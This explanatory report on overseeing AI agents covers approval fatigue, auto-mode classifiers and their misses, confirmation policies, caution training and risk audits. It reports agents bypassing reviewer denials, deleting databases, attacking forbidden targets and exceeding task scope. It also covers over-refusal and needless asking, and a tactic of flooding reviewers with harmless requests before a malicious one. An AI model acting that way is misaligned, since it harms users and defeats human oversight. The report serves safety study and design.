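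Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which it takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it checks. The same Anthropic users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which is better evidence, although they may reject plans for being bad rather than dangerous.

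*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, based on interviews with software practitioners, that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learned its permissions from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's careless approvals as standing permission.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded the sessions on the company's harm scale. Severe harm (7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

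The pipeline had already selected these sessions, so the percentages don't show how often either mode causes harm. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flagged all six along with some harmless ones. If it flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. These counts are invented, and nothing suggests the pipeline was that uneven. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

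Reviewers were more attentive in two independent studies. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but it has already filled the report with raw invoice data that the user said not to share.

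The volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when shown an ordinary approval prompt, but 24.2% when the prompt quoted the user's original restriction and explained what the action would do in light of earlier steps. They approved 32.5% when shown a chronological log of the same facts, though the difference between the log and the explanation could be due to chance. The explanatory prompt also increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 14%.

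At an invented wage of $60 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 28 cents and raise h from 45% to 76%. With $50,000 at stake, that is worthwhile when p is above about 2 in 100,000, ignoring the extra refusals. So when a serious risk justifies showing a prompt, adding an explanation is usually worthwhile too.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through one simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant. This group blocked only 54% of the excessive actions, although the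 model had referred all seven.

Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so their approvals weren't necessarily errors. In both independent studies, bad requests were far more common than in ordinary work, which probably kept people alert. The table shows how much the choice of study affects the rule, still assuming a $50,000 loss and a cost of 50 cents per question.

| Reviewer | Share of bad actions caught (h) | Worth asking when p is above |
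|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompt | 76% | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| Anthropic's testers, average | 13.6% | 7 in 100,000 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 requests | 5% | 20 in 100,000 |

A company can estimate h for its own staff by planting harmless requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic's vendor did.

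### Approval fatigue

People who see many routine requests pay less attention to each one, a problem known as approval fatigue. Each question therefore makes the reviewer worse at answering later ones, a cost that the 50 cents leaves out. In Anthropic's study, the share caught fell by 12 percentage points over 50 or more requests, or roughly a quarter of a point per request. If 40 more requests follow, each with an expected loss of $5 (also an invented figure), losing a quarter of a point on all of them costs another 50 cents, which brings the question's total cost to $1.

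*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, asking about all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, the best result possible for that reviewer. As Turan points out, the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, and nobody has measured the curve for real reviewers of agents.

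An attacker could exploit the same weakness by making an agent produce dozens of harmless requests before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, 50 such requests gave the attack a 40% chance of success when the agent's policy was to ask about most routine actions. When the policy was to ask about roughly a quarter of them, the reviewer stayed fresh, and the attack failed until the attacker had triggered about 100 requests.

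Approval fatigue is worse when the prompt gives the user little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

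The experiments in *Shall We Approve?* suggest that whoever approves a command should see what it did in a trial run. The same command to clean and rebuild a project may delete temporary files in one folder and the source code in another. An automatic checker that saw the whole conversation but not the command's effects let harm happen in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of harmless ones that looked identical. When the checker also saw the trial run's effects, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. The tests didn't include human reviewers, but they also can't see what a script contains from the command that runs it.

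### Auto mode's two-stage classifier

Auto mode, which asks a model instead of a person, is now Claude Code's starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, a proposed action goes through these steps:

1. File reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without a check.
2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
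3. If the answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the run ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results, which could contain planted instructions. Without those results, it can't always determine where the agent got the name of a file or job.

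The second stage reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses from 6.6% to 17%, so whether it is worth having depends on how large a loss a missed action could cause. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and each false alarm costs 50 cents (invented figures). The second stage then lets through about one more dangerous action and avoids about 810 false alarms, which saves $405. It is worth having if a dangerous action costs less than about $390 on average. For actions that could destroy a production database, the first stage alone would be better.

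Anthropic has since made a similar distinction. The August version of auto mode has "hard deny" rules for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Approving one deletion doesn't authorize the next one either. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made it worse overall.

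A short question to the user may work better here than a general safety prompt. People may be poor at spotting a dangerous command, but they know what they meant by "old branches". The agent should name the targets in its question: "Delete these 14 branches on the shared server, including three that colleagues created?"

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the independent test that found an 81% miss rate for auto mode, also shows that edits inside the project skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the usual cleanup tool was missing, agents often edited the underlying records instead, and auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions in those cleanup tasks. Among the actions the classifier did check, the false alarm rate was 31.9%. Ji, Li and colleagues made the requests deliberately ambiguous, so they don't regard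 their results as contradicting Anthropic's.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex shows how such a check can save human attention for harder questions. In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions sent to it. The agent found a safer way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A person can think carefully about three questions, but the reviewer has to catch the actions that need a person's judgment. In a synthetic test, it missed about 10% of the overeager actions.

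### Results with a confirmation policy

Under a confirmation policy, the agent itself must decide when to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models with and without a policy that requires approval before actions such as purchases and certain messages. The tests simulated office work with email, browsers and sales software.

| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
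|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI designed these adversarial tests to create opportunities for mistakes, using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to finish each task. The rates are therefore much more useful for comparing the columns than for predicting how often a purchase will go wrong in an ordinary office.

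The policy lowered Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions almost to Astra's rate without the policy. Astra is a newer model with more training in when to be careful. The policy also cut Astra's rate by about a third, but it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. An agent usually recognizes when it is buying something, but it may not recognize that sharing a document will reveal confidential data, and a rule about asking first doesn't help in that case.

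The rates also don't measure how many unnecessary questions the policy caused. A policy that required approval for everything could reduce the recorded number of unauthorized transactions to zero while users approved transactions without checking them.

### Stopping instead of asking

Sometimes nobody is available to answer an agent's question, or no answer would make the action safe enough. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested whether agents can recognize these situations. The researchers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious possible consequences. Each model ran under three conditions: a standard prompt, a prompt with a sentence saying that it could quit, and a prompt with strict instructions to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. The strict prompt also told agents not to quit if they could first learn more through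 safe actions.

In one task, the user asked the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the standard prompt, an agent sent everything to the first address. An agent that had permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. Under the strict instructions, the agent stopped and asked which address to use.

On a 0–3 scale, the strict instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.03. Permission to quit, without the strict instructions, raised safety by only 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

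| Model | Safety, standard → strict | Helpfulness, standard → strict | Tasks quit under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Quitting seems to reduce helpfulness very little in these results, partly because most models already scored poorly. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before it could quit, so its score had little room to fall. The tasks were also risky by design. An agent that quit 72% of routine tasks would be useless, and the study didn't test routine tasks. One model, Qwen3-32B, both simulated the tools and graded the results, and all the agents date from 2025 or earlier. The more reliable finding is that agents tend to continue unless they have clear instructions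 on when to stop.

Agents may also press on after a refusal. OpenAI tested agents just after the automatic reviewer had denied a request. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the work environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but PocketOS lost its database after an agent looked for a way around a login problem. A rule to stop therefore needs to be enforced outside the agent, as with Anthropic's limit of three blocks in a row.

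### The costs of too much caution

The most obvious drawback of stopping to ask is unfinished work. If an agent asks a question at 6 p.m. and nobody sees it until 9 a.m., any work that depends on the answer is delayed by 15 hours. Trębacz and colleagues say that approval requirements often made long background sessions impossible. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that adopt it may already have been more productive. An agent can reduce the delay by continuing with other parts of the task and saving its questions for later.

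Asking too often can also reduce safety, because people start approving requests by habit or switch the checks off, as many Claude Code users have done. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automatic reviewer that users can barely control.

Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve this. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed each action individually. Yan didn't isolate the reason, and assigned some participants to this group after random assignment ended. But choosing "ask" often seems to have postponed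 the decision until people were more inclined to say yes.

A confirmation policy should therefore use "ask" only when the reviewer knows something the agent can't find out. An illustrative policy for a small firm might look like this:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit project files under version control | Proceed | Someone can restore the saved version |
| Buy supplies for under $50 | Proceed, up to $150 a week | At 50 cents a question, even a perfect reviewer is worth asking only if more than 1 purchase in 100 is wrong |
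| Delete branches on a shared server | Look up who uses them, then ask with a list | Only the user knows which branches they meant |
| Pay a new supplier | Ask, showing the account number and where it came from | The number may come from a planted message |
| Delete a production database | Stop | A tired reviewer could approve it, so an authorized employee should do it personally |

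## Training an agent to keep to a risk limit

A confirmation policy protects a database only if the agent realizes that the command it is about to run falls under the policy. Sandboxes and action classifiers catch some of the cases it overlooks, but an agent also makes thousands of small choices that nobody checks, such as whether to overwrite a file or save a copy first. Its developer can influence those choices through training. Four habits matter most for residual risk:

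- Noticing a risk unprompted. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, models nearly always knew that an action was risky when asked about it, but usually acted unsafely anyway when they were the agent.
- Preferring reversible steps, such as moving a folder to the trash instead of deleting it.
- Asking at the right moment, which is after the agent has looked up what it can and before it changes anything.
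- Accepting a refusal. An agent that can't log in, or whose command a check has blocked, should find a safer way to finish or report that it is stuck.

### How OpenAI trained its coding agents

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. A programmer might correct a line in a file, for example, and the agent, finding a change it hadn't made, might restore the old version. To prevent this, the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and rewards make the behaviour that earned them more likely. The training of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, went roughly like this:

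1. The agent starts a task.
2. A simulated user makes edits that conflict with the agent's work.
3. The agent carries on.
4. It earns a reward if it hasn't reverted the user's edits.

OpenAI also added instructions telling the agent to sort out conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

Cleaning up is harder, because the agent has to remove some changes and keep others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training an agent to revert its own changes after a long run while protecting simulated user work that nobody had told it to protect. Resetting the whole project would also erase the user's work, so the agent has to keep track of who changed what.

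The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the kind of case it had trained on, but did worse than its predecessor at cleaning up. It had apparently learned to leave the user's edits alone while working, but not when undoing its own work. GPT-5.5 improved greatly after training on cleanup itself, but still failed to preserve the user's work in over 40% of these tests, if the scores are shares of test cases. The tests are deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often an agent destroys something in ordinary use.

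### The scores before the GPT-5.6 deletions

OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. For GPT-5.6, it stopped relying on these instructions and tried to train the caution in, while letting the agent work more independently. On the test of avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round. OpenAI described this as slightly lower, though the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%. The difference isn't huge compared with the variation between rounds, since GPT-5.5 had scored 0.90 in April.

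OpenAI also published a combined score for finishing a difficult task without overwriting anything. Both models scored 0.44, even though Sol avoided damage less often than GPT-5.5. Sol made up the difference by completing the task correctly in about 53% (0.44 ÷ 0.83) of the runs that avoided damage, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. A company worried about lost data should therefore look at the avoidance score by itself.

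Within days of the system card's publication, users reported that Sol had deleted home folders and a production database. The scores could not have predicted this, because the test measures whether an agent overwrites changes that someone has planted in its workspace, whereas the home folders were lost when the agent misused a system setting. The card's more relevant warning was that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, and found that instructions emphasizing persistence could make the problem worse. Persistence also helps an agent finish long tasks, so a developer who rewards finished work may be unintentionally training the agent to persist.

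### Penalty, constraint or written policy

Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone doesn't specify how much risk it may take. The simplest way to express a limit in training is a fixed penalty for harm. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for finishing a task and loses 1,000 for causing serious harm (invented figures). If it maximizes its points, it will take any action needed to finish as long as the chance of harm is below 1 in 1,000. How often it causes harm will then depend on the tasks it is given. If most are harmless, serious harm will be very rare. If many carry a risk just under 1 in 1,000, the agent will accept all of them, and the harm rate will be close to 1 in 1,000.

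A constraint sets the rate directly and lets the penalty adjust. It is a way of solving the constrained decision problems used to plan for robots, and its standard form, called a Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, R(π) is the average reward it earns, C(π) is the average number of serious harms per action, and d is the highest rate the developer allows. λ (lambda) is the penalty per harm, which can't be negative. Training changes π to make L as large as possible. After each batch of practice, it also updates the penalty:

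new λ = λ + η × (measured harm rate − d), or zero if that is negative

The step size η (eta) controls how quickly the penalty changes. Suppose d is 1%, η is 100 and the penalty starts at 10 (invented figures again). If 3% of the actions in a batch cause harm, the penalty rises to 12, and the agent becomes more careful. If the rate then drops to 0.5%, the penalty falls to 11.5. When the method works, the penalty settles at a value that keeps the harm rate at the limit. If the agent can easily stay below the limit, the penalty falls to zero.

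A third approach is to write the limit as a policy and supply it when the agent runs. OpenAI trains its models to follow both the company's own rules for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that a customer's developers can change. The company can then update its rules without retraining the model, and a bank and a hobbyist can use the same model with different confirmation policies.

The agent still has to learn to follow the policy, and how well it does so varies by test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions in OpenAI's own test of confirmations, but in the harder office simulations it made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of cases with a confirmation policy.

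| | Fixed penalty | Adjusting penalty | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer chooses | The cost of each harm | The highest harm rate | Rules in words |
| How to change it | Retrain | Retrain | Edit the text |
| Resulting harm rate | Depends on the tasks | Near the limit on the training tasks, if anyone can measure it | Unknown until someone measures it |
| Likely failure | The price is too low for some tasks | Real tasks differ from the training tasks | The agent doesn't see that a rule applies |

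These methods work well together because a developer can use penalties to teach an agent to follow written policies, and a customer can then write the policy. The policy should name actions and targets, such as "ask before deleting anything on the shared server". An instruction to keep the risk below 1 in 100,000 would depend on the agent's estimate of a very small probability, and such estimates are seldom reliable.

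### Too few harms to learn from

An adjusting penalty can enforce a limit of 1% because an agent at that limit would cause about ten harms in a batch of 1,000 actions. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, an agent at the limit would cause no harm in 99 out of 100 such batches. The penalty would fall slightly after each of those batches and rise by 99 times as much after the one with a single harm. These changes balance out on average, but a typical batch would look the same whether the agent's true rate was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, so the developer would learn almost nothing from it.

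The agent would also learn little. If it needs 500 examples of harm to recognize the pattern, and harm occurs once in 100,000 actions, it needs 50 million practice actions. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent still has to encounter a harm before the penalty can affect it.

The practical solution is to make dangerous situations common in training, as OpenAI did by having the simulated user interfere. Suppose 1 in 10 practice tasks contains a trap, and the untrained agent falls into 1 in 5 of the traps (invented figures). It then causes harm in 2% of tasks, so 25,000 tasks provide the 500 examples.

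The developer can also set a target that is easier to measure this way. If 1 in 1,000 real actions is dangerous, and the agent gets 1% of the dangerous ones wrong, the overall harm rate is 1 in 100,000. The developer can train for the 1% error rate on dangerous cases alone, and a few thousand test cases are enough to check it. But someone has to work out from logs how often real actions are dangerous, and the built cases have to resemble real ones, both of which are hard. For example, a developer who never thought of a misdirected HOME setting wouldn't have built a case for it.

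Frequent traps in training can also make the agent overestimate risk in real work, much as giving harmful examples extra weight inflated CORA's scores. In training, 1 in 10 tasks is dangerous, so the odds of danger are 1 to 9. If only 1 in 1,000 real actions is dangerous, the odds are 1 to 999, which is 111 times lower. A warning sign that correctly makes the agent 50% sure of danger in training would then mean a chance of only 1 in 112, or about 0.9%, in real work. If a mistake would waste $20 of work and a question costs 50 cents, asking is worthwhile at 50%, where the expected loss is $10, but not at 0.9%, where it is 18 cents.

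If the agent produces an explicit risk score, a developer can correct it by dividing the odds by 111. If the agent has only learned a habit of asking, there is no number to correct, so the developer would have to add ordinary tasks to the training, penalize unnecessary questions, and then check the agent on a realistic mix of tasks. A company could instead leave the agent slightly too cautious where a mistake would be very expensive. For example, even a 0.9% chance of destroying a $50,000 database is well worth a question.

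### Whether the caution lasts

Developers usually train a model for many purposes, so later training might undo the caution. Earlier research on chatbots found that even harmless additional training could weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this with agents that face risky but legitimate requests. In one task, the user's disk is nearly full and the agent has to free as much space as possible, presumably without deleting anything important.

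The experiment used 144 tasks with simulated tools. Plaut first had 27 models attempt every task, and two of those models graded each of the 3,888 attempts from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut then trained four small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of attempts at the same task in which one scored much higher than the other. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to produce the better attempt. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing, with three random splits. The model that graded the training examples never graded the final test.

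Before safety training, all four models tended to act at the first opportunity. When asked to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin, one model guessed the new dose and entered it in the record. After the training, it asked what the dose should be.

Plaut measured how much of the safety gain remained after a second round of training for helpfulness:

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

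A persistence of 1 means the second round did no damage, and 0 means it erased the gain. The average was 0.84 at both training strengths, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.79–0.90 and 0.76–0.94. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. In the reverse order, helpfulness gains almost disappeared, with average persistence of 0.11 and 0.04.

Training that made models lastingly more cautious also made them less helpful. Across all the training combinations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and the relationship was fairly close (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). Training on both goals at once led to the same trade-off, though this may be partly because it had fewer usable examples. A model can still do well at both. One grader gave GPT-5.1 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, while the four small models got 1.4 to 1.7 for safety.

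The result is encouraging, but Plaut used only one training method and one set of tasks, and couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo the caution. Commercial developers train far larger models for much longer, often with rewards for finishing difficult tasks. They should measure caution again after each stage of training instead of assuming that 84% of it will remain.

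### Teaching reasons or rules

Developers also have to decide whether to train an agent on rules or on the reasons behind them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026 for use in training, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. It replaced a list of standalone principles, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It calls for special caution with destructive actions because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. This is close to the rule of weighing the burden of asking a question against the expected loss, but an agent can apply it without estimating a probability.

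Some evidence suggests that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than training it on examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training involved giving advice and the test involved acting. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. GPT-5.3-Codex's poor cleanup scores fit the same pattern.

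Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, relies more on rules. It puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows yet how well models will follow it.

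Microsoft's rule addresses the risk that an agent given reasons will still reason its way to the wrong answer. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test tokens had concluded that it had permission. A firm rule against using other people's accounts leaves less room for such reasoning. But a rule works only when the agent recognizes that it applies. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database may not have thought it was working around anything when it used a stray token.

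For routine tasks, it seems best to give an agent firm rules for the few actions where a wrong exception could do the most harm, and reasons for everything else, because no list of rules could cover every file it might delete. Anthropic's constitution combines rules and reasons in this way, though its firm rules concern much larger dangers than lost databases.

### Failures to look for

Training can make an agent safer by making it refuse harmless work. Plaut's typical scores show how this can happen:

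| Agent's behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | 3 | 0 |
| Completes it directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is unclear and offers options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

A developer who rewards safety alone gives the agent no reason to prefer careful work to refusal, since both score 3. If the developer adds the two scores, careful work scores highest with 6, but unsafe completion gets 3 or 4 and refusal only 3. An agent that can't do the task carefully may then learn that acting unsafely scores at least as well as refusing. To detect excessive refusal, a developer can test the agent on harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, such as deleting a folder that really is temporary.

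An agent that asks about everything is harder to spot, because each question looks responsible. OpenAI has built a test for one form of this behavior, where an agent avoids a task by seeking permission even though the request is clear and no policy requires approval. A company can also count questions per 1,000 harmless actions before and after training. If the count rises from 5 to 50 and the agent catches no more dangerous actions than before, the training has only moved work to the reviewer, who will also get worse at reviewing.

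The most serious failure is when an agent behaves well only in cases like those in its training. GPT-5.5 did best at reverting only its own changes, but when OpenAI had it continue real internal tasks in a simulator, it acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. It was also more likely to ignore limits on what it could change and to take action when the user had only asked a question. Almost all of this misbehaviour was minor, but the cleanup training was supposed to stop the model from treating other people's work as its own.

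Tests that the developer writes after training give better evidence, because the agent can't have practised on them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions across many tasks, then gave the model extremely difficult hacking exercises with an easier target planted outside the permitted area. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting.

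Astra did worse in a similar test by the UK AI Security Institute, which put it in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. Still, even a model with broad training in respecting limits seems to need the important ones stated explicitly in its instructions.

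Improvements may also fail to carry over to the next model. In September 2026, Kobie reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI was holding back Astra's successor because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. A company that relies on an agent's trained caution should repeat its tests before switching to a new version, and include some dangerous cases it has never shared with the developer.

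## Auditing whether the limit is kept

The office agent's budget allowed each payment a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious loss. Suppose the agent makes its 500 payments in a year and none causes a serious loss. That record is consistent with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per payment, but also with a much higher one, so an auditor has to work out how high the risk could be.

### What a clean record can show

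If each payment fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n payments in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the upper bound on p is the value that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 500 clean payments the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 600 times the limit. Getting it down to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean payments, and at 500 a year the office would need 600 years. One failure along the way raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the wait to about 950 years.

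The office could find out much sooner that it is over its limit. Its whole budget is 0.01 expected serious losses a year, so if the agent keeps to it, the chance of a loss in any given year is at most 1%. A loss in the first year is therefore a strong reason to suspect that the true risk is higher. Ten years without a loss are much weaker evidence that the agent is within the limit, because an agent at ten times the limit would still have a 37% chance of causing no losses in that time. This reasoning applies only to an office chosen in advance, because among 1,000 offices that all use their full budgets, about ten will have a loss each year through bad luck.

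The same rule applies to published results. Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack agents with planted instructions, and reported that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.4%. However, they came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If the repeats add no information, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the bound rises to about 4%. The right bound is between these two figures and depends on how much the outcome varies between runs of the same scenario.

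That zero is also weak evidence that auto mode itself works. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The attacks were also designed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks designed against a current model might succeed more often.

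Rates based on a few failures are also uncertain. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Estimating it to within 3 percentage points would take about 600 cases.

### Pooled logs, dangerous cases and near misses

A developer can pool the logs of many customers. A thousand offices like this one make 500,000 payments a year, so collecting 300,000 clean payments would take about seven months. But the pooled rate may not apply to every office. Suppose 999 offices have no risk at all and one, with a badly kept list of suppliers, has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 (invented figures). The pooled rate would be 1 in a million, which is within the limit, even though that one office's rate is 100 times the limit.

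The count restarts with each new model version. If versions last three months, each office makes 125 payments with each version, so it takes 2,400 offices to reach 300,000 payments. Pooling also doesn't make linked failures independent. A flaw that no office triggered during those three months could still affect every office in the fourth month.

An audit can also make dangerous situations common, as developers do in training, and then weight the results by how common each situation really is:

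overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w is the share of real actions in each kind of situation, and r is the failure rate in that situation. Suppose 1 in 500 payments goes to a supplier whose bank details have just changed (an invented figure). If the agent handles 3,000 test cases of this kind without a mistake, its failure rate on them is below about 1 in 1,000, so such payments add at most 1 in 500,000 to the overall rate, which is a fifth of the limit.

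The weights need as much checking as the tests. If bank details have changed for 1 payment in 50, the same clean tests allow a contribution of 1 in 50,000, which is twice the whole limit. The ordinary payments are also still untested, and testing them would again take hundreds of thousands of cases. It's more practical to restrict them, for instance by letting the agent pay only accounts an employee has already confirmed.

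Near misses are more common than losses, so changes show up in them sooner. If a classifier with a 17% miss rate blocks 83 dangerous actions in a year, about 17 others get through. That number is uncertain because the miss rate was estimated from 52 cases. At a miss rate of 9%, about 8 would get through, and at 30%, about 36.

Someone also has to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous before counting them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but some of those blocks were presumably false alarms. A falling count could mean either that the agent is taking fewer dangerous actions or that the classifier has become worse at detecting them. A company can tell which by regularly planting dangerous-looking actions that can't run and checking how many the classifier blocks.

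### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Logs from customers arrive only after a model is in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates a model's failure rates before release:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message.
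2. Have the new model produce the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the existing list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, then measure how often it occurs. This is the forecast.
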